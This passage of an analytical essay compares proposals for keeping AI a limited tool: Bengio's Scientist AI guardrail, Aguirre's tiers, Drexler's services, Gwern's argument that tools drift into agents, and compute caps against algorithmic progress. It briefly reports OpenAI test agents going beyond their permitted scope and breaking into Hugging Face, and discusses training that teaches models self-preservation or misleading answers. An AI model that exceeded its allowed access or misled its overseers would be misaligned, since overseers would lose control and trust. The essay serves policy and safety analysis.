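Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the problem is the goals that AI models acquire in training. Developers train language models to imitate what people write, then reward them for answers that people like. He argues that imitation can pass on human aims such as self-preservation, and that rewards teach a model to please or mislead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would only explain and predict.

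The proposed system has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that might explain the data. The second answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that fit the evidence better. When the system processes the sentence "the vaccine is a hoax" from a website, it should treat this as evidence about why somebody wrote the sentence, not as text to imitate. It would answer a question about the vaccine with a probability, and it should have no preference about how anyone uses the answer.

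Keeping several theories matters because the best one may be wrong. Suppose an AI agent asks to change the settings of a water-treatment plant. One theory, with a probability of 95 percent, implies that the change is harmless, but another, with a probability of 5 percent, implies a one-in-five chance of poisoning the town. A system that considers only the first theory approves the request, while one that considers both finds a 1 percent chance of a mass poisoning and refuses.

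Bengio hopes to use Scientist AI as a guardrail of this kind around less trustworthy agents. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if the chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be very low for an agent that acts often. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a month is about 95 percent. With a threshold of one in a billion, it is at most 0.003 percent if the estimates are accurate. Nobody knows how to estimate the chances of such rare events that accurately in a world full of unfamiliar situations.

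Bengio also wants Scientist AI to speed up science by proposing explanations and the experiments that would best distinguish them, and to help researchers find out whether safe superintelligence is possible. So his design doesn't require a permanent limit on capability either. He and his colleagues expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer by bringing its answers closer to the ideal probabilities, whereas the usual worry is that more computing power makes agents more dangerous. Their expectation depends on training that really produces a system without goals.

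People could still turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to make him rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A program could do the same thousands of times an hour. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and think that laws and institutions would have to prevent it. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system that learned to favour such forecasts because they reliably come true would have something close to a goal.

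In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors to develop the idea. It doesn't seem to have shown a complete Scientist AI in public by late 2026, and the published case for the design is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues ran an early test of the guardrail before LawZero existed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they derived upper limits on the chance of harm and tried guardrails based on them in a simple computer game, where some of an agent's repeated choices cause an explosion. The game shows how the calculation works, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could do the same for an agent acting on the internet, where there are far too many possible theories to list.

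### Similar words, fewer restrictions

Microsoft uses much of the same language for a different purpose. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described very advanced AI that always serves people and has limited autonomy, and he rejected the idea of an unbounded system that pursues its own ends. His examples were a personal companion, help with clean energy, and medical AI that diagnoses better than doctors.

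A superhuman diagnostic system could fit easily within Aguirre's tiers. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that its diagnostic program solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20 percent, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines. But Suleyman described a product and an intention, both of which a future chief executive could change. He didn't propose a cap on computing power or a law that would bind his competitors. Aguirre's plan is meant to work even if the people running the companies don't share Suleyman's intention.

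Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can and should keep AI as a tool, but in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this doesn't require drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. If they are right, most of the measures Aguirre proposes are unnecessary, but ordinary regulation could come too late if AI becomes an independent actor sooner than they expect. They disagree with him mainly about the technology, since they want much the same relationship between people and machines.

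The AI pathways project of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, presents two alternatives to the race for AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI*, Foresight's Beatrice Erkers discusses a future based on tool AI, with human oversight and democratic control, and one based on d/acc. The difference matters for lock-in because many of Buterin's d/acc defences need no supervisor. A democracy can supervise AI tools well, but if it stops being a democracy, the supervisors will work for whoever takes over.

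### Tools in the hands of a tyrant

Drexler's arrangement would suit a secret police force. One service could transcribe telephone calls, a second could identify the speakers, and a third could rank them by how likely they are to organise a strike. An officer would read the top fifty names each morning and decide whom to arrest. Every service would be bounded and a human would make each important decision, yet these limits would do little to protect the people arrested. The officer could refuse to make the arrests, but if three services do the work of 10,000 informers, few people are left who could refuse.

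A dictator could use Scientist AI to predict which general is about to defect as easily as others could use it to predict a flood. Its guardrail depends on how someone defines harm, and a dictator might include criticism of the government. He would also have good reason to prefer this design to an ordinary agent, because a system with no aims of its own would never turn against him.

Aguirre's plan goes furthest towards blocking a permanent tyranny, because it would restrict human-level general agents. Drexler and Bengio explain more fully how AI could be extremely capable without escaping human control. None of the three designs replaces vaccines and clean air as protection against an engineered virus.

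| Design | What it restricts | Loss of control | Mass death from attack or war | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | AI carrying out its own plans | Partly, if people can judge the advice | No: attackers can follow advice too | No |
| Aguirre's tiers and limits | Combined autonomy, generality and intelligence; computing power | Yes, while the limits hold | Partly: restricts agents and published models, but many narrow tools remain | Partly: restricts machines that could replace a state's staff, but leaves surveillance |
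| Drexler's services | The scope, budget and duration of each task | Yes, if services stay separate and people keep choosing | Indirectly, through better defences; misuse remains | No |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Goals | Yes, if training really produces a system without goals | Partly, where a guardrail blocks harmful requests | No: the owner defines harm |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Whatever the company chooses | Only by the company's promise | No specific protection | No |
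| Buterin's d/acc | Little; it favours defensive technology | Little | Yes, where defence is possible | Partly: some defences work without a central authority |

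## Do limited AI tools stay limited?

All the designs for tool AI leave some decisions to people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people won't keep making those decisions for long. Despite the title, the argument doesn't depend on what any machine wants. It has three premises:

1. An agent that acts earns more for its owner than a tool that only advises.
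2. A system that chooses its own data and computations learns better than one that takes whatever people give it, so agents will also be more intelligent.
3. Some people will choose the better system, and they will outcompete those who don't.

If all of this is true, a world of tools is unstable even if most people would prefer it.

The claim about earnings comes from the fact that people become a bottleneck as AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine minutes to investigate an insurance claim and an employee takes one minute to approve the result, removing the employee would save a tenth of the time. If a new model works a hundred times faster, the investigation takes about five seconds and the employee accounts for 92 percent of the time, so removing her would make the whole process twelve times faster. People can also make the results worse. In tournaments where people played chess with computer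 help, grandmasters chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The claim about learning is less obvious. Suppose a system has to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug becomes toxic, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. If it chooses doses at random, it needs a thousand or more tests to find the answer to the nearest milligram. If it uses earlier results to choose each dose, halving the range every time, it needs ten. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

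Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to just give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can. Gwern admits that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only the systems' performance, not their safety.

### What 2025 and 2026 have confirmed

The premise about earnings has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments come close to a direct test of the bottleneck argument. As the argument predicts, debaters with an AI coach still moved opinion less than the much faster AI did by itself, although the AI coached them before the conversations and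 didn't advise them during them.

The premise about learning has held up in part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model trained to predict text and had it practise on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct ones. The model's success rate on a single attempt at a set of American maths competition problems rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. Trial and error adds a great deal, but the model had already learned most of what it knew from a fixed collection of text, and people chose the problems.

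All this practice also took place inside a computer. A system that chooses its own calculations is an agent in a much weaker sense than one that sends e-mails or moves money. A company could train a system this way and then sell it purely as an adviser. Gwern's second premise therefore supports training systems as agents more than it supports letting them act in the world.

But such an adviser would have most of an agent's skills. Aguirre accepts in a footnote to Keep the Future Human that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. He suggests deliberately training systems to plan poorly, or training "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the system less useful to many customers.

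### General and specialised systems

A system that handles only one subject is the easiest kind to keep as a tool, so the limited path would be more attractive if specialised systems also performed best. In mathematics, they used to. In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and some of the proofs took up to three days.

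A year later an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal level without tools. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't trained the model specifically for olympiad problems, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Specialised systems were still keeping up. *LEAP* (2026), a study of a general Google model as a theorem prover, notes that a specialised prover called Aristotle also reached gold-medal level in 2025.

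In 2026 general models moved on to research. In February OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. At least five of the proofs were probably correct, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a "general-purpose reasoning model" had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow much faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them showed that δ can be 0.014.

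The proof uses algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with points on a surface. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, so it could not have found this proof. General systems may do so well in mathematics because the idea that solves a problem often comes from a distant part of the subject.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group solved one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

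Mathematicians soon found problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He advises treating the claims about single agents and single prompts as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

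Even a proof in Lean can leave doubts. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, just not the one in the paper. An OpenAI manager had also exaggerated earlier, in October 2025, by saying that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found solutions others had already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

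The October papers are weaker evidence than their number suggests. OpenAI calls the model only an "internal frontier model", so it may have had a lot of special training in mathematics. The May proof is better evidence that general systems have overtaken specialised ones, because outside mathematicians checked it and OpenAI says its model was not trained specifically for mathematics. Specialised software is still useful as a checker and assistant. For example, Hilbert, one of the systems *LEAP* uses for comparison, combines a general model with a specialised prover.

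In biology, general models haven't replaced specialized ones in the same way. No chatbot appears to predict a protein's shape as accurately as AlphaFold without running AlphaFold itself. Protein predictors learn from laboratory measurements, and more internet text is a poor substitute for that data.

Broader models do seem to perform better within biology. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) found that one model could predict how proteins combine with drugs, DNA and other molecules more accurately than programs that each handled only one of these. *AlphaGenome* (Avsec et al., 2025) described a model that predicts many different effects of a change in DNA and matched or beat the best alternatives in 24 of 26 tests. The developers of each model ran the comparisons themselves. Both models are broader than their predecessors, but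 neither could plan an experiment or do an everyday task such as booking a flight.

General models are strongest where the work consists of giving advice. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. General models can also operate specialised ones, so a narrow tool can remain the best at its job and still become part of a general agent. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025), a team of language-model agents, with some human guidance, used AlphaFold and other programs to design 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19. Two of them looked promising in laboratory tests.

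### How a predictor becomes an agent

In a passage Gwern quotes, Karnofsky described tools and agents as nearly the same program, except that a tool's last step reports the best action and an agent's carries it out. He found this reassuring because programmers could keep that step separate from the calculation. But it also means anyone who can replace the last step can turn the tool into an agent.

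With a language model, a short program is enough. A travel agency that wants to rebook passengers from a cancelled flight could do it like this:

1. The program sends the model the goal and a list of available commands, such as searching for flights, reserving a seat or e-mailing a passenger.
2. The model replies with text, as it always does. This time the text is a command to search for seats to Madrid tomorrow.
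3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text so far.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model and asks for the next command. This continues until the model writes that everyone has a seat.

The model itself hasn't changed, since it still only produces text. Hobbyists built a program of this kind, AutoGPT, within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it often got stuck because errors accumulate. If a model chooses the right command 95 percent of the time, it finishes a 50-step job without a mistake only 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy the figure is 61 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 95 percent. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better. A company that only wants its tool to give more accurate advice is therefore also making it a better agent.

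*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that planning ability will build up in tools until somebody uses it in an agent. It suggests that researchers should perhaps speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools that plan, so that agents arrive while there is less planning ability for them to use. This approach makes sense only if nobody can prevent dangerous agents. If a limit could hold for even ten years, hurrying to build them would waste those years.

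The tool's advice can also encourage its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be the owner's most capable resource, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself. A manager who asks for the cheapest way to run a warehouse might be told to let the AI run it, and that advice might be correct.

A law that restricts only the design of AI systems would miss all this. Under Aguirre's tiers, a general and intelligent system with little autonomy only has to be registered before training. A customer who connects it to a program like the travel agency's could move it into the highest permitted tier without training anything. The law would also have to cover people who connect models to bank accounts, servers or laboratory machines. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for long chains of automatic requests and refuse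 them, though they may look much like requests from ordinary office software. If the model is open-weight, the company can't see how people use it on their own computers.

### Ways of keeping tools limited

Narrow training data gives much firmer protection than a rule that the system may only advise. If somebody put AlphaFold in a loop, it would still only predict the shapes of molecules, because its training data contains nothing about people or bank accounts. Such systems can also take little compute to train. *Keep the Future Human* puts AlphaFold's at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's.

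Many jobs that look narrow need broad knowledge. Aguirre's example is driving. A small AI can drive a car fairly reliably, but it needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely. He thinks developers might divide a fixed amount of computing equally between general training and training in one field, which could produce superhuman ability in that field and near-human ability elsewhere. Such a product would be very useful, but it would also have the general ability that an agent needs.

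Developers can instead train a general model on data that leaves out dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They found that the filtered models lost no ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

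This is an encouraging result for open-weight models, whose users can remove most other safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody included it in the question, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the developers removed. The models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts. There is also no obvious way to filter out autonomy, because examples of people making and carrying out plans are far more widespread than facts about a particular virus, and appear in novels, cookery books and office e-mails.

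Liability would make autonomy more expensive. An agent that runs a warehouse might save its owner $10 million a year compared with a tool that advises the manager. If the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $300 million of damage, liability adds an average of $6 million to its annual cost, and the agent is still the better choice. At 5 percent, liability adds $15 million and the tool is better. The incentive to choose tools therefore weakens as agents have fewer accidents. That is reasonable for warehouses, but liability gives little protection against a rare catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

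Buyers may also prefer predictable tools even if no law requires them. Drexler expects narrow systems to win on economic grounds, and *Keep the Future Human* notes that the cost of running large models is already pushing companies towards smaller, specialised ones. But many of these smaller models copy part of a large model's ability, so somebody still has to build the large one. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places. Buyers saw such risks in 2026, when AI agents went beyond their permitted scope, including OpenAI agents under test that broke into the technology company Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

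After an accident, people may restrict automatic systems rather than go back to tools. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Trading firms kept using automatic systems, but added more automatic checks and ways to shut them down. Many buyers of AI will probably want a similarly restricted agent, with a short list of permitted actions. A shop's agent might refund up to $50 by itself but need a person's approval to refund more. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce that limit, which is far easier than proving that the model is safe. But if the agent handles small refunds well for a year, the shop will save money by raising the limit to $500, and its competitors will have the same reason to raise theirs.

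## Can a limit on computing power hold while algorithms improve?

Rules about what an AI system may do are hard to enforce, because a customer can add a short program or raise a spending limit. Most plans for a limited path therefore also restrict something physical, the computing power used for training. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories produce nearly all the advanced chips. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need enormous buildings and power supplies.

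Watching only a few famous companies wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

A limit on training compute caps the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number from the model's design, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can get a similar figure from the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 percent of full speed for 29 days, they perform about 10^25 FLOP.

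*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is easy to calculate and hard to cheat on, because a developer who uses less of it with the same algorithm gets a weaker model. But as algorithms improve, training the same model takes less compute. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

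### How long a cap lasts

Suppose a law caps training at 10^25 operations, a number that legislators already use as a threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The cap is therefore lower by a factor *K* of 50. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer at the cap can do what used to take 10^25 × *g*^*t* operations. The cap permits Grok 4's level of capability once *g*^*t* equals *K*, which happens after

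*t* = ln *K* / ln *g* years.

That is about 3.6 years if efficiency triples every year, or 1.4 years if it improves sixteenfold every year. Each tenfold cut in the cap adds only 2.1 years at the slower rate and ten months at the faster one. A secret run ten times larger than Grok 4's would make the same difference.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of Grok 4's training run, so even at the start it would not hold capability at Grok 4's level. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a developer at the cap could after three years train the equivalent of a run 54 times as large as Grok 4's.

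A law capping training at 10^25 operations would have banned GPT-4 but allowed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much better Chinese model released two and a half years later, in September 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scored 65.9 on an index that averages ten tests, while GPT-4 scored 21.5. The index somewhat overstates the improvement, because it includes kinds of task that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

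### Why estimates of progress differ

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which examined models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the factor was about four, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

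Ho, who helped produce the threefold figure, no longer trusts it much. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he explains that the analysis assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. It also left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study that Ho co-wrote, estimated a factor of six. His best guess for all training is now ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between two and fifty.

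The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI took a series of test scores and, for each one, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year. When he gave more weight to the scores with better data, the average was a factor of about 60.

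One of these lines implies a twofold improvement each year and another nearly 30,000-fold, and many rest on only five or six models. A critic in the comments added that developers increasingly train for the tests, and that newer models do more of their reasoning after training. But the critic also predicted that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek's score with about 3 × 10^23 operations, nearly a thirteenfold reduction, so the two disagreed much more about the method than about what would happen.

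Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when a cap would permit today's capability, since today's large models already exist and others can learn from them. Aguirre's accounting rule would make it illegal to learn from a model over the cap, but outsiders often can't tell how a developer produced its training data. Once capped models had caught up, nobody could lawfully build a larger one to learn from, so further progress would probably be slower.

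Algorithms might improve much more slowly under a limit, because some help mainly at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models. In small experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Much of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries may therefore come from one or two old ones, which help more as companies spend more on training. If companies had to stop increasing the size of their training runs, that benefit would stop growing. However, the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, and the experiments didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account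 for much of the recent progress.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency improves by only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. The lifetime of the cap therefore depends heavily on what one measures:

| Estimate | What it measures | *g* | Years until a cap of 10^25 permits Grok 4's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
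| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms at 10^23 operations | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 1.7 |
| Scher, median | Catching up | 16 | 1.4 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up | 60 | 1.0 |

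A cap that nobody adjusts seems most likely to last one to four years. The longest estimates leave out better data and post-training, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

### What the calculation leaves out

A cap might slow the algorithmic research that would make it less effective. Many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers need big experiments to find out which are worth keeping. But a cap on the size of each run doesn't limit how many runs a company makes. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took most of the rest. A company could obey the cap and still run smaller experiments on nearly all the chips it has now.

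A cap on training also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it, which weakens the cap because a model can achieve more if it computes for longer. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 5 percent of attempts, and a test can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the model has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one correct solution, without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and longer reasoning can bring models trained with less than 10^25 operations up to the level of the best ones. These methods work much better in mathematics and hacking than in work where nobody can quickly check the answer. They also take a lot of chips, so the most dangerous uses might still need a large data centre that inspectors can watch.

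A cap on training also does nothing about models that already exist. Epoch AI extrapolates that around 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. He would let people keep using today's models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. Under such a plan, today's capabilities would remain available, and the cap would only delay more capable models.

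A cap would also shrink the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, but that gap was measured while both kinds of model were improving. If a cap stopped the leaders, the others could catch up in about that time, and criminals could then run the best permitted models without safeguards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the most capable models will come from a few actors with a great deal of compute as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, but that reassurance no longer applies once the law forbids the larger runs.

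Better hardware doesn't change a limit on the number of operations, but it makes the limit cheaper to break, because the lower price of computing adds to the savings from better algorithms.

### AI that does AI research

All these estimates of *g* come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, a loop called recursive self-improvement, efficiency could improve much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to find out how far the leading companies have automated their research.

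AI developers report large effects from using their own models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's staff that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also says its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Lines of code and compute use measure activity more than discovery, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

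METR also let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find more. Agents may therefore use up the easy ideas quickly and leave the rest to human researchers, at least for now.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would accelerate even if companies added no staff or chips. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

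1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows. They estimate this at about 1.
2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, which is the least certain of the three.
3. How much capability grows when efficiency grows. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if it went from providing no help to providing Anthropic's fourfold gain over that period, the increase would be only about 9 percent per point. The product of the two quantities would then be about 0.56, so the loop helps but can't yet sustain acceleration by itself.

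Like the cap, the result depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed. The calculation assumes that efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold, Ho's best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a fourfold gain would exceed it. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would not, because it amounts to about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate very rough and think the effect per point is rising. The finding is therefore good evidence against a runaway so far, but gives little assurance about 2027 or 2028.

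Ho thinks a shortage of compute will probably prevent an extreme acceleration, but he gives roughly a 15 percent chance that, once AI research is automated, efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a model trained within the 10^25 cap could match Grok 4 after about four months.

### Keeping a cap effective

A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improve, and both Aguirre and Barnett provide for this. If efficiency tripled each year, the regulator would have to cut the cap from 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^22 over five years to hold capability constant. A hundred chips could perform that many operations in 12 days. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10^20, which a single chip could reach in three days. Inspectors would eventually have to look for individual computers as well as watch data centres.

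A cap that low would also block useful tools. If AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, it needed roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, twice the limit in the faster case. The law would need exemptions for narrow systems, and inspectors would have to check each training run's purpose as well as its size.

Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes it easier to spread training over many small sites. He thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a rule like this. Few people can advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work. But ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres. A researcher might move abroad or work in a secret military programme, and a method for making a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well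 for a general one. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching researchers would accomplish much less, and a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few.

Control of the chips would make the other measures easier. Barnett proposes chips that work only after their location is verified, export controls on the machines that make chips, and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. These measures need to come early, since governments will find it very hard to recover chips that have already spread. Inspection would also have to be continuous, because a large data centre could exceed a cap within a day. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. At that speed, it could exceed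 a cap of 10^25 operations in about 18 hours.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

If companies kept their chips and researchers kept working during a pause, AI capability might increase sharply when the pause ended. Lee's figures imply that the largest data centre of late 2025 could then complete a training run 40 times larger than the cap within a month, without any new construction. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 450 times the cap.

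How much algorithmic progress can raise capability under a compute cap depends on whether the new algorithms need large-scale training to work. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues compares two simple models, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute and *C* is capability. In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*. If *A* and *T* both start at 1 and researchers improve *A* to 100 during a pause that holds *T* at 1, capability rises to 100. If training compute then increases tenfold after the pause, capability also rises tenfold, to 1,000.

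In the other model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so *C* is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. Capability stays at 1 throughout the pause, however good the algorithms become. When developers get ten times as much compute, it rises to 10 × 10, or 100. So if algorithms depend on scale, a cap restrains capability more effectively while it lasts, but capability jumps further when it ends.

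The stored-up ideas might be fewer than this suggests. If the law forbids large runs, researchers can't test whether an algorithm works at large scale, and they would have little reason to look for one that does. Cunningham and colleagues expect that people under a long-term limit would instead look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. That would reduce the jump, but it would also make the limit ineffective sooner.

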